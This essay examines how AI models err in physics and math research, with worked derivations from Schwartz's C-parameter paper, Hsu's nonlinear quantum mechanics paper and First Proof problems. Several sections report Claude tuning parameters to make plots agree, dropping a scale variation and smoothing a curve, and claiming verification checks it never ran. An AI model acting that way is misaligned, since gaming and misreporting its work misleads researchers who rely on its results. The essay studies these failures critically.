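The hard function $H$ describes the production of the quark, antiquark and gluon. Each jet function $J$ describes how much the radiation inside one jet adds to $c$, and the soft function $S$ does the same for the low-energy gluons. The delta function requires these contributions to add up to $c$. Each function involves only one energy, so it contains no large logarithms when evaluated at that energy. A standard equation is then used to bring all the functions to a common scale.

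Schwartz and two colleagues had earlier derived a formula of this form for two other event-shape measures, thrust and heavy jet mass. The earlier formula looks right for the C-parameter because the hard function, which concerns only the original three particles, is the same for all three measures. But the jet and soft functions depend on what is being measured.

### The wrong central formula

Claude's draft had the wrong factorization formula, and all the later results depended on it. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without modifying it. Schwartz writes that even he didn't notice at first, because it looked natural. He doesn't name the system, but the formula most likely came from earlier work on thrust and heavy jet mass, since he asked for a new jet function and the paper contrasts its own with the standard one for those quantities. Reviewing that earlier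 work was the first task in Claude's plan.

The difference between the jet functions is easy to see near the symmetric arrangement of three jets. To leading order, only momentum perpendicular to their plane raises $C$ above 3/4:

$$C-\frac34=\frac{3}{2Q}\sum_a\frac{p_{a,x}^2}{E_a},$$

where $p_{a,x}$ is the perpendicular component of particle $a$'s momentum. Suppose that one jet splits in two, with combined mass $m$, in a plane tilted by an angle $\phi$ from the plane of the jets. The formula gives

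$$c=12\,\sin^2\!\phi\;\frac{m^2}{Q^2}.$$

The standard jet function depends only on $m^2$. If it is used in place of the correct function, a split within the plane is treated the same as one at right angles to it, although an in-plane split adds nothing to $c$.

To correct the jet function at the first order, the paper replaces $m^2$ by $12\,m^2\sin^2\phi$ and averages over $\phi$. The average of $\ln(12\sin^2\phi)$ is $\ln3$, so the new function contains logarithms of 3 that the standard one lacks. They matter for a routine test. Each function depends on an arbitrary reference scale $\mu$, but the physical result must not, and the paper shows that this requires three coefficients to satisfy $\gamma_H=\gamma_J+\gamma_S$. Its values are

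$$-6C_F-\beta_0-2\mathcal C\ln3=\left(-6C_F-\beta_0-4\mathcal C\ln3\right)+2\mathcal C\ln3 .$$

Here $C_F=4/3$ is the strength with which a quark radiates, $\mathcal C=17/3$ is the combined strength for the three jets, and $\beta_0$ describes how the coupling changes with energy. With the standard jet function, the term $-4\mathcal C\ln3$ is missing, so the two sides differ by about 24.9. This is nearly as large as the left side, which is about $-28.1$ with five types of quark. The test would have shown immediately that this jet function was the wrong one, as long as the soft function was correct and nobody had adjusted a coefficient to make the equation balance.

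Neither assumption was safe, because the draft's soft function rested on an unproved claim and Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree. When Schwartz questioned a $\ln3$ that seemed wrong, Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". Schwartz does not say whether this was the same $\ln3$.

Schwartz needed hours to establish that the jet function was wrong. After a short prompt saying that the treatment of the jets was wrong and telling it to derive a new jet function from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated everything that followed. Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard tests to run, such as independence of $\mu$ and agreement with known lower-order results. Claude ran each test in about five minutes, and each one revealed more bugs.

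The draft contained a second formula from the wrong setting. For exactly three massless particles, with $x_i=2E_i/Q$, the C-parameter is

$$C=\frac{6(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)}{x_1x_2x_3}.$$

Claude derived the factorization formula, which describes events with additional particles, from an expression that never exceeds 3/4 and so cannot describe any event above the shoulder. Schwartz noticed this while reading section by section and told Claude to start from the definition for any number of particles, then expand it for three jets with additional radiation. Claude did so without trouble.

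### Soft gluons: linear or quadratic?

The draft stated in two places that a weak gluon of energy $\omega$ raises $C$ by an amount proportional to $\omega/Q$. It gave no derivation. Schwartz thought that the setup looked wrong and asked Claude to start again from scratch. Claude then found that the contribution is quadratic in the momentum perpendicular to the plane, and wrote it as $\tfrac32k_x^2$. With the energies that this shorthand omits, the result is

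$$\delta C=\frac32\,\frac{k_x^2}{\omega Q}=\frac32\,\frac{\omega}{Q}\sin^2\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the gluon and the plane of the jets.

The linear rule gives the right general size but misses the dependence on direction. A gluon with one percent of the total energy raises $C$ by 0.015 if it leaves at right angles to the plane and by less than 0.004 if it leaves at 30°. If it stays in the plane, it doesn't change $C$ at this order. Units and orders of magnitude alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

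Schwartz classes this as an unjustified assertion, which is fair, since the draft cited no source. Claude may also have borrowed the linear rule from the earlier work, as the paper notes that for thrust the soft contribution is a linear projection of the gluon's momentum. After the correction, Claude still could not evaluate the integral for the soft function. GPT solved it, and Claude put the solution into the paper.

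### A shortcut in the code

Claude also had to turn the resummation formula into a program. According to Schwartz, it kept simplifying the formula to match patterns from other examples. The program multiplied the ordinary logarithmic terms by a Sudakov factor, which suppresses them close to the shoulder. The correct expression for the resummed part is instead

$$\frac{\alpha_s}{2\pi}\,A\!\left(\tfrac34\right)\left[1-R(c)\right],$$

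where $\alpha_s$ is the strong coupling, $A(3/4)$ fixes the height of the distribution just below the shoulder, and $R(c)$ falls to zero at the shoulder.

The two versions differ in the limit that matters most, as $c$ goes to zero. The correct expression approaches the height on the other side of the shoulder, so the distribution is continuous at this order. In the product, a Sudakov factor that vanishes like $R$ falls faster than the logarithms grow, so the resummed part disappears.

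A common test is to switch off the resummation and check that the ordinary logarithmic terms return. A formula that multiplies those terms by a Sudakov factor passes automatically, because the factor becomes 1 and leaves them unchanged. Claude admitted this after hours of debugging. The test provides some evidence for the published version, because its resummed expression and logarithmic terms come from separate formulas. Schwartz brings the energy scales gradually together and shows that the two curves converge.

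### A constant that three models missed

Schwartz had Claude write out every step of the detailed calculations and asked GPT and Gemini to check them. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but he found a few cases in which all three had missed terms. In one, involving the modified minimal scheme, none of the models could account for a leftover $\log4\pi$ that the scheme should remove, and it took his own reading to find it. He does not explain where it came from.

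One way to get such a constant is to apply a familiar rule to the wrong kind of pole. In Kazakov's example, it is enough to subtract the single pole $1/\varepsilon$ and the constant $a=\log4\pi-\gamma_E\approx1.95$ beside it. The soft function at the shoulder has a double pole, for which

$$\frac{(4\pi e^{-\gamma_E})^{\varepsilon}}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac1{\varepsilon^2}+\frac a\varepsilon+\frac{a^2}2+\dots$$

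Removing the two infinite terms still leaves $a^2/2\approx1.91$, which contains $\log4\pi$. The correct procedure absorbs the factor $4\pi e^{-\gamma_E}$ into the reference scale $\mu$ before the expansion, so the factor does not appear in the result. The two procedures agree for a single pole, so someone who has practiced only on single poles has no reason to prefer the correct one.

### Altered plots and checks that never happened

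Schwartz describes two further problems that helped wrong formulas survive, though neither was itself a borrowed formula. The first concerns the uncertainty band in the main plot. An approximate prediction depends on arbitrary scales in the calculation, and an exact one would not, so physicists vary the scales and use the spread in the results as a rough measure of what they have left out. Schwartz asked for variations of the hard, jet and soft scales. Claude dropped the hard variation because it made the band too wide, and then adjusted the curve to make it look smoother.

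By that stage, Claude no longer found any mistakes when Schwartz asked it to look for them, so he concluded that he would have to check every step himself. The published band again includes variation of the hard scale from half to twice its central value. It covers a grid of 495 combinations of settings and is about 15–20% on either side near the shoulder. The corrected plot looks similar to the altered one, so a reader could not have told from the altered plot alone that it was wrong.

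Claude also reported checks it had not performed. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that the formulas reproduced the known lower-order terms, it produced documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. In one, Claude argued that the coefficients were "constructed to satisfy" the standard consistency condition, and so assumed what the check was supposed to establish. Schwartz challenged the documents one by one, and Claude then conceded that they verified nothing.

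Repeated line-by-line checks helped. Schwartz kept asking Claude for them until it found nothing new, because it tended to stop after one error. He also wrote standing instructions that banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" as substitutes for a calculation, which he says helped a little, but not enough.

### A correct charge, rescaled

Schwartz's project was long, and several errors overlapped. Liu and colleagues give a much cleaner example from their tests, in which the whole error is one factor. It concerns a theory with three related versions of the electromagnetic field, labeled by $a$, and a field $\phi^a$ whose typical size is $v$. The problem specifies a symmetry of the theory, under which the fields change by

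$$\delta A^a_\mu=\frac1{ev}D_\mu\phi^a,$$

where $e$ is the coupling and $D_\mu$ is a derivative adapted to the theory. It asks for the Noether charge, the conserved quantity that belongs to this symmetry, in terms of

$$Q=\frac1v\int d^3x\,E^a_iD_i\phi^a,\qquad g=\frac1v\int d^3x\,B^a_iD_i\phi^a .$$

These are the electric and magnetic charges, so $Q$ is no longer the collision energy.

To find the answer, multiply the momentum of the field by its change and integrate over space. The ordinary electromagnetic term in the Lagrangian contributes $E^a_i$ to the momentum, and a second term, with strength $\theta$, contributes $\theta e^2B^a_i/8\pi^2$. Each is then multiplied by $D_i\phi^a/(ev)$, which gives

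$$\mathcal Q=\frac Qe+\frac{\theta e}{8\pi^2}\,g .$$

Kimi-K3 derived exactly this, then multiplied the result by $e$ so that the first term would be the electric charge in its usual normalization. Its final answer was $Q+\theta e^2g/8\pi^2$. But the problem had fixed the normalization by specifying $\delta A^a_\mu$, so the extra factor made the answer wrong.

The way physicists use this charge also fixes the factor. They use it to show that a magnetic monopole in such a theory has an electric charge that depends on $\theta$. The argument requires the charge used in it to take only whole-number values, because a full rotation has to leave the theory unchanged. The expression that Kimi-K3 first derived takes whole-number values, while the rescaled one takes multiples of $e$.

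Liu and colleagues call this a strong-prior error, meaning that a familiar result replaces what the problem specifies or what the model itself derived. They apply the term when the answer would have been correct if the model had kept to the specification or its own derivation. They mention similar cases, including one in which a model derived a quantity with the sign the problem required and then reversed the sign.

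Such errors made up 23.4% of failures among the higher-scoring half of the models and 13.4% among the rest. The higher-scoring models still made fewer of them, because they failed much less often. Combining these shares with the models' accuracy gives a rate of roughly one problem in a hundred for the higher-scoring half and four in a hundred for the rest.

### Why conventions invite this error

Most borrowed formulas conflict with something in the new problem, such as a particle's mass or an additional dimension. A formula written in a different convention may not, since both versions are correct and describe the same physics. The familiar version matches the textbook and often passes checks of units and limiting cases. It conflicts only with a choice of convention that the author made, perhaps once, many pages earlier.

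In the shoulder calculation, for example, the coefficient of the single logarithm depends on the variable used. In terms of $c$, it is $3C_F+\beta_0/2$, about 7.8 with five types of quark. An earlier analysis by Catani and Webber used $C-3/4$, which adds $2\mathcal C\ln(8/3)$ to the coefficient and brings it to about 18.9. The two results agree, because expanding $\ln^2c$ in terms of $C-3/4$ produces the extra term. But combining the coefficient from one paper with the variable from the other gives the wrong distribution.

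Schwartz reports that Claude kept returning to textbook defaults when the project used a non-standard convention, even after he had made it write the convention down. A correct definition at the start of a derivation is therefore weak evidence that the later steps use it.

The January 2026 version of his paper still contains two slips of this sort. It first prints the formula for $C$ with a factor of 3/2 in front of a sum that counts each pair once. That factor belongs to a sum that counts each pair twice, and here it would put the shoulder at 3/8. A few pages later the paper uses the correct factor, 3. The main text also gives the product of two jet directions as 3, while the appendix that calculates it gives 3/2, which is correct for the paper's definition. Neither slip affects the results, but both remained after about 110 drafts and after checks by three models and an expert.

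A formula copied exactly from its source can also be wrong. The paper uses a published expression for the distribution below the shoulder and notes that the original has a misprint in one denominator. Checking the formula against the source would not have revealed the misprint, but comparing it numerically with simulated collisions, as the paper also does, can.

### Have newer models stopped doing this?

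Claude Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, so Schwartz's experience with it should not be taken to describe current systems. By spring 2026 he was using language models in all his research. That October, he wrote in *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) that models seem to know more, make fewer mistakes and have better ideas. He had used Claude to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and to look for applications in other fields. At first, the connections Claude found were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so he brought in specialists to choose better questions.

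Other physicists report progress on long calculations of the kind that gave Claude trouble. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes how Claude calculated a particle-scattering formula with nine loops in a simplified relative of the strong-force theory, a challenge he had issued only a month earlier. Anthropic paid him for the article, but he says on his own blog, 4gravitons, that he was free to give his opinion. He explains there that the problem had a clear recipe, developed over several papers, and that good AI systems can now carry out such recipes consistently. He doubts that they could have done so six months earlier.

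That result is good evidence that models can keep a long calculation consistent. It is less informative about how they handle borrowed formulas, since the method was already known to suit the problem. Work on open problems is more relevant, because a model has to judge which known methods apply. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two such problems, both related to the search for a quantum theory of gravity.

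AI models now also find some errors in physicists' work. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and that several of its apparent failures turned out to be subtle errors in the human solutions. The physicist Andreas Karch, who wrote one of those solutions, now gives the model one of his old papers each day to check for mistakes, and it has comments on nearly every paper.

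## Answers to a different question from the one asked

An author can answer an easier question than the one asked even if every step before the conclusion is correct. Suppose someone has to decide whether 91 is prime, finds that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, and concludes that it is prime. The divisions are correct, but they show only that 2, 3 and 5 are not factors. The conclusion is false because 91 is 7 times 13.

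In a misreading, the author has the wrong problem in mind from the start, which often shows where the author restates the problem. In a substitution, the author can restate the problem accurately but later switch to a test or construction that is easier to handle. Openly proving a special case, as ChatGPT did in its partial answer to Question 6 of First Proof, is not an error. Unlike a derivation with a borrowed formula, which has a false line somewhere, a substitution can be true at every line, so a reader has to compare the conclusion with the question.

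### GPT-5 and nonlinear quantum mechanics

The Hamiltonian is the operator that determines how a quantum state changes with time. In ordinary quantum mechanics it does not depend on the state, so the equation of motion is linear, meaning that the sum of two solutions is another solution. Physicists have long wondered whether quantum mechanics is exactly linear. In *Relativistic Models of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Kibble (1978) made the parameters of simple field theories depend on averages in the current state, and in 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed a general nonlinear version of quantum mechanics.

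In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, published in Physics Letters B, Hsu (2025) asks whether nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics can be compatible with relativity. The paper's main idea came from GPT-5. Hsu explains in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he was testing models on his own 2014 paper about nonlinear quantum mechanics. GPT-5 summarized it well and then suggested a new approach, which Hsu developed using some models to propose steps and others to check them.

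### The Tomonaga–Schwinger condition

Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. There are therefore many equally good ways to cut spacetime into slices, each slice being all of space at one moment, and a relativistic theory must give the same predictions for all of them. Physicists call this foliation independence. As nLab's *Tomonaga-Schwinger equation* recounts, Tomonaga and Schwinger wanted a form of Schrödinger's equation that did not depend on one observer's time. Their equation moves a slice $\Sigma$ forward near a single point $x$ and leaves the rest where it is:

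$$i\hbar\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)}|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle=\mathcal H(x)\,|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle .$$

Here $|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle$ is the state on the slice, $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, and $\delta/\delta\sigma(x)$ is the rate at which the state changes as the slice moves at $x$. The Hamiltonian density $\mathcal H(x)$ is the contribution of the point $x$ to the Hamiltonian.

Now take two points $x$ and $y$ that are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other. Neither is earlier than the other in any absolute sense, so moving the slice at $x$ and then at $y$ must give the same state as moving it in the opposite order:

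$$\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)}\,\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(y)}\,|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle=\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(y)}\,\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)}\,|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle .$$

In a linear theory, the condition reduces to $[\mathcal H(x),\mathcal H(y)]=0$. The bracket is the commutator, $[A,B]=AB-BA$, which is zero if the order of $A$ and $B$ makes no difference. The reduced condition is an instance of microcausality, the rule that local quantities at spacelike-separated points commute.

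Hsu adds a term $N_x$ that depends on the state. Moving the slice at $y$ changes the state, and this can change $N_x$. Applying the equation in both orders and subtracting gives

$$[\mathcal H(x)+N_x,\;\mathcal H(y)+N_y]+i\hbar\,(\delta_yN_x-\delta_xN_y)=0,$$

where $\delta_yN_x$ is the change in $N_x$ that results from moving the slice at $y$. The algebra is right.

### What Hsu claims for it

Hsu applies the condition to three kinds of nonlinear term. The simplest, which follows Weinberg, is $\lambda\langle O(x)\rangle O(x)$, where $O(x)$ is a local quantity, $\langle O(x)\rangle$ is its average in the current state and $\lambda$ sets the strength. It satisfies the condition if microcausality holds. A nonlocal variant, which also uses averages at distant points, violates the condition even if microcausality holds. By Hsu's calculation, a model that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran designed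 to respect causality also violates it. In their model, the term at $x$ depends only on averages in the past light cone of $x$, the region from which light could have reached $x$.

Hsu describes the condition as necessary, but a theory that satisfies it may still conflict with relativity for another reason. He also objects to the local term. In a linear theory, the same operator carries the fields forward in time regardless of the state, which preserves their commutators. Under nonlinear evolution the operator depends on the state, so Hsu sees no guarantee that fields that commute on one slice will still commute on a later one. He concludes that microcausality breaks down and that nonlinear terms generally violate the condition.

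### Oppenheim's objection

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim first criticized the paper on his blog, superposer, in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), and then in a short manuscript, *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The manuscript starts with Hamiltonians that do not depend on the state and compares them with nonlinear ones of the same form. In the table, $P(x)$ is another local quantity, and $G_R(x,y)$ is zero unless $y$ lies in the past light cone of $x$.

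| Term at $x$ | Linear form | Nonlinear form | Condition, according to Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | $O(x)$ | $\langle O(x)\rangle O(x)$ | Both satisfy it |
| Depends on distant points | $\int d^3y\,O(y)P(x)$ | $\int d^3y\,\langle O(y)\rangle P(x)$ | Both violate it |
| Depends on the past | $\int d^4y\,G_R(x,y)\,O(y)P(x)$ | $\int d^4y\,G_R(x,y)\langle O(y)\rangle P(x)$ | Both violate it |

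Replacing an operator by its average makes a theory nonlinear but doesn't change any of the results. They depend on whether the term at $x$ involves other points, so Oppenheim infers that the condition tests locality. He adds that the local nonlinear theory still conflicts with relativity, as Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed in 1990 and 1991. The condition therefore passes a theory that should fail, and doesn't detect the actual problem with nonlinearity.

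The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri accepts most of this, but points out in *AI's First Physics Paper* that the linear nonlocal terms fail because their commutators are not zero, whereas the nonlinear ones fail because of $\delta_yN_x$. The new part of Hsu's condition therefore does respond to state dependence, but only if that dependence is nonlocal.

### How Alice's measurement changes Bob's Hamiltonian

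The Gisin–Polchinski argument depends on entanglement and measurement, and Hsu's condition involves neither. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and each has one particle of a pair in the singlet state

$$|\Psi\rangle=\frac{|\!\uparrow\downarrow\rangle-|\!\downarrow\uparrow\rangle}{\sqrt2},$$

where the first arrow is Alice's spin along a vertical axis and the second is Bob's. Let $Z_B$ be $+1$ if Bob's spin is up and $-1$ if it is down, and let his Hamiltonian be the nonlinear $H_B=\lambda\langle Z_B\rangle Z_B$. Up and down are equally likely, so $\langle Z_B\rangle=0$ and $H_B$ vanishes.

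Alice now measures her spin and finds it up. Bob's spin is then certainly down, $\langle Z_B\rangle$ is $-1$, and his Hamiltonian is $-\lambda Z_B$. It has changed at once, however far away he is. To express this as a commutator, let $P_A$ be the operator that keeps only the part of the state in which Alice's spin is up. It commutes with $Z_B$, but

$$P_AH_B|\Psi\rangle=0,\qquad H_BP_A|\Psi\rangle=\lambda(-1)(-1)\frac{|\!\uparrow\downarrow\rangle}{\sqrt2},$$

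and therefore

$$[P_A,H_B]\,|\Psi\rangle=-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt2}\,|\!\uparrow\downarrow\rangle .$$

Oppenheim gives the coefficient as $+\lambda/2$, which does not follow from this state. The calculation above uses the normalized state after the measurement. Without normalization, $\langle Z_B\rangle$ is $-1/2$ and the coefficient is $-\lambda/(2\sqrt2)$. The error does not affect Oppenheim's argument, which only requires a nonzero result.

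A changed Hamiltonian is not yet a message, though. Bob's spin points along the vertical axis, and $H_B$ can only rotate it about that axis, so Bob has nothing new to measure. To send a message, Alice can tilt her measuring axis by an angle $\theta$. Bob's spin then lies along the tilted axis, pointing one way or the other depending on her result. In one case $\langle Z_B\rangle=\cos\theta$ and in the other $-\cos\theta$, so the spin rotates about the vertical in opposite senses. After a time $t$ it has turned through an angle of size $\varphi=2\lambda t\cos\theta/\hbar$. In both cases its average component along $y$, the horizontal direction at right angles to Alice's axis, is

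$$\langle Y_B\rangle=\sin\theta\,\sin\varphi .$$

If $\theta$ is 45° and $\varphi$ has reached 90°, Bob finds the spin up along $y$ in 85% of pairs, compared with 50% if Alice had left her particles alone. With enough pairs, he can tell whether Alice measured her particles sooner than light could travel from her to him. In linear quantum mechanics, the spin would rotate in the same direction whichever result Alice got, so the two components along $y$ would be opposite and their average over her results would be zero.

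This argument itself assumes that Alice's measurement changes Bob's state immediately. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, drop this assumption. In their nonlinear theory of gravity, a measurement changes local states only where light from it could have arrived, and they find that nobody can signal faster than light.

### Does the local theory fail Hsu's condition after all?

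If Hsu were right that microcausality breaks down, the local theory would fail too, and much of Oppenheim's objection would lose its force. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that it doesn't break down. In the standard way of setting up the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation, the fields evolve as if they were free, and only the state responds to the interaction. The nonlinearity therefore has no effect on the fields' commutators. Moving the slice at $y$ changes $\langle O(x)\rangle$ by an amount proportional to

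$$\langle[\mathcal H(y),O(x)]\rangle=0,$$

so $\delta_yN_x$ vanishes and the local theory satisfies the condition.

Hsu also cites his 2014 result that nonlinear evolution instantly entangles distant systems, but the case against this part of the paper is strong. Diósi replies that the nonlinearity in that work was nonlocal from the outset. If the nonlinear term is local, the Hamiltonian of each of two unentangled systems depends only on that system's own averages, so the systems evolve separately and stay unentangled. Kajuri likewise suspects that microcausality survives, and Fedida and Kent regard Hsu's analysis as rebutted.

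Diósi and Oppenheim disagree about how the local theory conflicts with relativity. Oppenheim says that it violates Lorentz invariance, the symmetry behind special relativity, while Diósi says that it stays covariant and loses only causality, through measurements on entangled particles. On Diósi's view, Hsu's condition is a sound test of whether evolution between measurements depends on the slicing, and the local theory correctly passes it. The substitution is then narrower than Oppenheim claims, because it replaces a question about relativity as a whole with one about evolution without measurement. On both accounts, a nonlinear theory can satisfy the condition without being compatible with relativity, and Hsu's general conclusion that nonlinear terms violate the condition is wrong.

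Hsu replied in the comments under Oppenheim's post. Kaplan and Rajendran believe their model escapes the Gisin–Polchinski argument, and Hsu asked whether Oppenheim agreed. He noted that the model fails the new condition and suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He said he might agree that the older results make nonlinearity very hard to accommodate, but he still thought the question was worth studying in quantum field theory, because people keep proposing nonlinear models and real no-go theorems are notoriously hard to produce.

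This is a reasonable defense of the project. Kajuri also thinks the result on Kaplan and Rajendran's model may be the most important in the paper, since nobody he knew of had shown in print that the model violates causality. But the result may not hold. Hsu's calculation allows moving the slice at $y$ to change averages at earlier points, in the shared past of $x$ and $y$. In Fedida and Kent's theory, too, the Hamiltonian at $x$ depends only on the past of $x$. They argue that moving the slice at $y$ doesn't change that past, so the extra terms vanish. If the same reasoning applies to Kaplan and Rajendran's model, the model satisfies the condition, and the last nonlinear entry in Oppenheim's table changes as well.

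Kajuri raises a separate problem with the starting point. In the 1990s, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that in more than two spacetime dimensions, even a free field's evolution between arbitrary slices generally does not correspond to a unitary operator (one that preserves total probability) on the usual space of states. Hsu answered that their result concerns evolution over a finite distance, whereas his condition concerns infinitesimal steps, which could fail to commute for a different reason. The distinction is legitimate, but it does not answer Oppenheim's objection.

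### Reviewers who missed the exchange

Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, to review Hsu's paper. None identified the flaw until he prompted them explicitly. Gemini called the paper a breakthrough, then changed its verdict when he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 did better, saying that the paper contributed nothing new, but it also missed that the condition tested something else.

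People missed it as well. Hsu had published on this subject, and the paper passed peer review. Oppenheim first complained only that the paper was unnecessary, and had no reason to think it wrong. He added the more serious objection to his post on 7 December, after looking more closely. Claude Opus 4.5 then polished his own manuscript and simulated a round of peer review, but the manuscript still has the wrong coefficient.

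Hsu had warned of "large volumes of subtly incorrect output" if non-experts use AI in frontier research, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. In this case, that sort of trouble arose even though an expert was in charge throughout.

### A Markov chain built from its own answer

A much simpler substitution occurred in First Proof. A Markov chain is a system that jumps at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Its stationary distribution $\pi$ is a set of probabilities for the states that the jumps leave unchanged. Lauren Williams's Question 3 specifies such a distribution as a ratio of two polynomials,

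$$\pi(\mu)=\frac{F^*_\mu}{P^*_\lambda},$$

where the states $\mu$ are the possible orders of a list of numbers $\lambda$, and asks for a nontrivial chain that produces it. Abouzaid and colleagues state what "nontrivial" means: the description of the jump probabilities should not use the polynomials $F^*_\mu$.

Without that requirement, anyone can answer in one line. From every state, jump to $\mu$ with probability $\pi(\mu)$. Then

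$$\sum_\eta\pi(\eta)\,\pi(\mu)=\pi(\mu),$$

so $\pi$ is stationary. The recipe works for every distribution there is, and so explains nothing about this one. The model's answer, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee classed as a silent reformulation, had the same defect, because it built its chain from the distribution that the chain was supposed to explain. A chain of this kind can have exactly the right stationary distribution, with a valid proof, and still not answer Williams's question.

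Ben Dali and Williams (2026) give a real answer in *A Probabilistic Interpretation for Interpolation Macdonald Polynomials*. They treat the numbers in $\lambda$ as labels of particles on a ring, with zero marking an empty site. A bell rings at a random site. The particle there moves clockwise and displaces one with a smaller label, which displaces another, until a particle reaches an empty site. The vacancy at the bell's site then moves to site 1 and travels back toward the bell, possibly displacing particles on the way. All the probabilities are simple expressions in the polynomials' variables, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $t$.

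The smallest case has two sites and one particle. With $x_1=x_2=4$ and $t=1/2$, the bell rings at site 1 with probability 2/5, and the particle ends up at site 2. Otherwise the bell rings at site 2, and the particle ends up at site 1 with probability 2/3. The particle is therefore at site 1 after 40% of steps, which matches the value from the polynomials.

In this case the particle's previous position has no influence, so the chain is numerically identical to the trivial one. The two answers differ only in where the numbers come from. In larger cases the chains themselves differ, but both would still pass a check of the stationary distribution, and only a reader who remembers that the chain had to be "nontrivial" would reject the trivial one.

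More persistent use of AI may have produced a proper answer to Question 3. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos list it as one of two questions they solved with AI, though they were still auditing the solutions when they wrote. They warn that one prompt isn't enough.

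## Derivations whose steps do not establish the conclusion

Any short piece of a Möbius band has two sides, which one can paint red and blue. The whole band has only one side, because if the colors continue around the half twist, red meets blue. An argument that treats every piece correctly and then asserts the result for the whole has a compatibility gap, because it does not show that the pieces fit together.

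An invalid method can give a correct answer even in school arithmetic. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. A physics derivation can also reach a true conclusion through invalid steps, so comparing the conclusion with a known answer doesn't show whether the steps are valid.

### Smoothing a surface piece by piece

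Question 8 of First Proof, by the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid, concerns surfaces in a four-dimensional space whose coordinates are two positions, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and two momenta, $p_1$ and $p_2$. A surface is Lagrangian if, for every piece of it, the signed areas of the piece's projections onto the $(q_1,p_1)$ and $(q_2,p_2)$ planes add up to zero. Abouzaid asks whether a surface made of flat Lagrangian faces, with exactly four faces at every vertex, can always have its edges and vertices smoothed while remaining Lagrangian, and the answer is yes.

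Near a single vertex, the proof is linear algebra. Let $\omega(a,b)$ be the sum of the two signed areas for the parallelogram with sides $a$ and $b$, and let $v_1,v_2,u_1,u_2$ point along the four successive edges at the vertex. Neighboring edges span a face, so $\omega$ vanishes for each neighboring pair, leaving only $\omega(v_1,u_1)$ and $\omega(v_2,u_2)$. Neither can be zero, because in four dimensions $\omega$ cannot vanish on every pair among three independent directions. After some relabeling and rescaling, both equal 1. A linear change of coordinates that preserves $\omega$ therefore turns the surface near any vertex into a product $C_1\times C_2$, where $C_1$ is a right-angled corner in the $(q_1,p_1)$ plane and $C_2$ is one in the $(q_2,p_2)$ plane. Rounding both corners smooths the vertex. The result is Lagrangian because its shadow on each plane is a curve, which has no area.

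The two best AI answers each gave a smoothing near every vertex, using essentially the same argument as Abouzaid's proof. Smoothing an edge by itself is just as easy, but the hard part is joining these local smoothings.

Rounding $C_2$ rounds the surface along the edges that run in the direction of $C_1$, so this rounding eventually meets the rounding from the vertex at the other end. Suppose the smoothing changes the flat faces only in a strip around the edge. By Stokes's theorem, the area that the rounded curve cuts off the corner must then be the same at every point of the edge. A circular arc of radius $r$ cuts off $(1-\pi/4)r^2$. If the arc has radius 0.1 at one vertex and 0.2 at the other, the areas differ by a factor of four, and no Lagrangian strip can join the two arcs, even though the smoothing works at each vertex separately.

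Abouzaid could tell that the AI proofs had a gap before he found it, because they moved each vertex and each edge into a standard position with no discussion of whether these choices were compatible. He then found the errors by reading carefully. One proof included the claim that the neighborhoods of the edges and the vertices could be disjoint, which is impossible because every edge ends at a vertex. The other smoothed the vertices first, which changed the surface near the edges, so the method for smoothing edges no longer applied.

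Nikhil Srivastava could rule out an AI proof of his Question 4 on similar grounds. The question concerns an inequality for polynomials with only real roots, and this inequality is false for polynomials in general. The proof never used the assumption that the roots are real, so its strategy could not have worked.

In his own proof, Abouzaid chooses a Lagrangian plane through every point of the surface and describes each smoothing by a function relative to these planes, which avoids separate coordinates at each vertex. At the vertices, he finds the planes by linear algebra. Along an edge, the space of allowed planes is contractible, so the choices at its two ends can be extended along it. The functions are then easy to combine, because a weighted average of smoothing functions, with smooth weights that add up to one, is also a smoothing function. Abouzaid says the AI proofs could also be repaired,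 but only with long calculations of coordinate changes that would become extremely burdensome in any generalization.

Corneli's AI-written draft for this question does discuss the joins. It says that the smoothings of vertices and edges "agree on the overlap" because smoothing a vertex changes nothing outside a small ball. That statement is false. The draft smooths a vertex by taking the product of two rounded corners, so a point far along an arm of $C_1$ and on the rounded part of $C_2$ is outside the ball but not on the original surface. If the surface were unchanged there, it would still have its crease and would not be smooth.

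### Is a missing argument an error?

Experts disagreed about whether the steps in Google DeepMind's answers to Question 8 established the conclusion. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the Aletheia system. All three experts approved the first version's proof after a quick reading. One of them then examined it more closely and found it sketchy in important places, with "some gaps, arguably errors", and the team withdrew the verdict.

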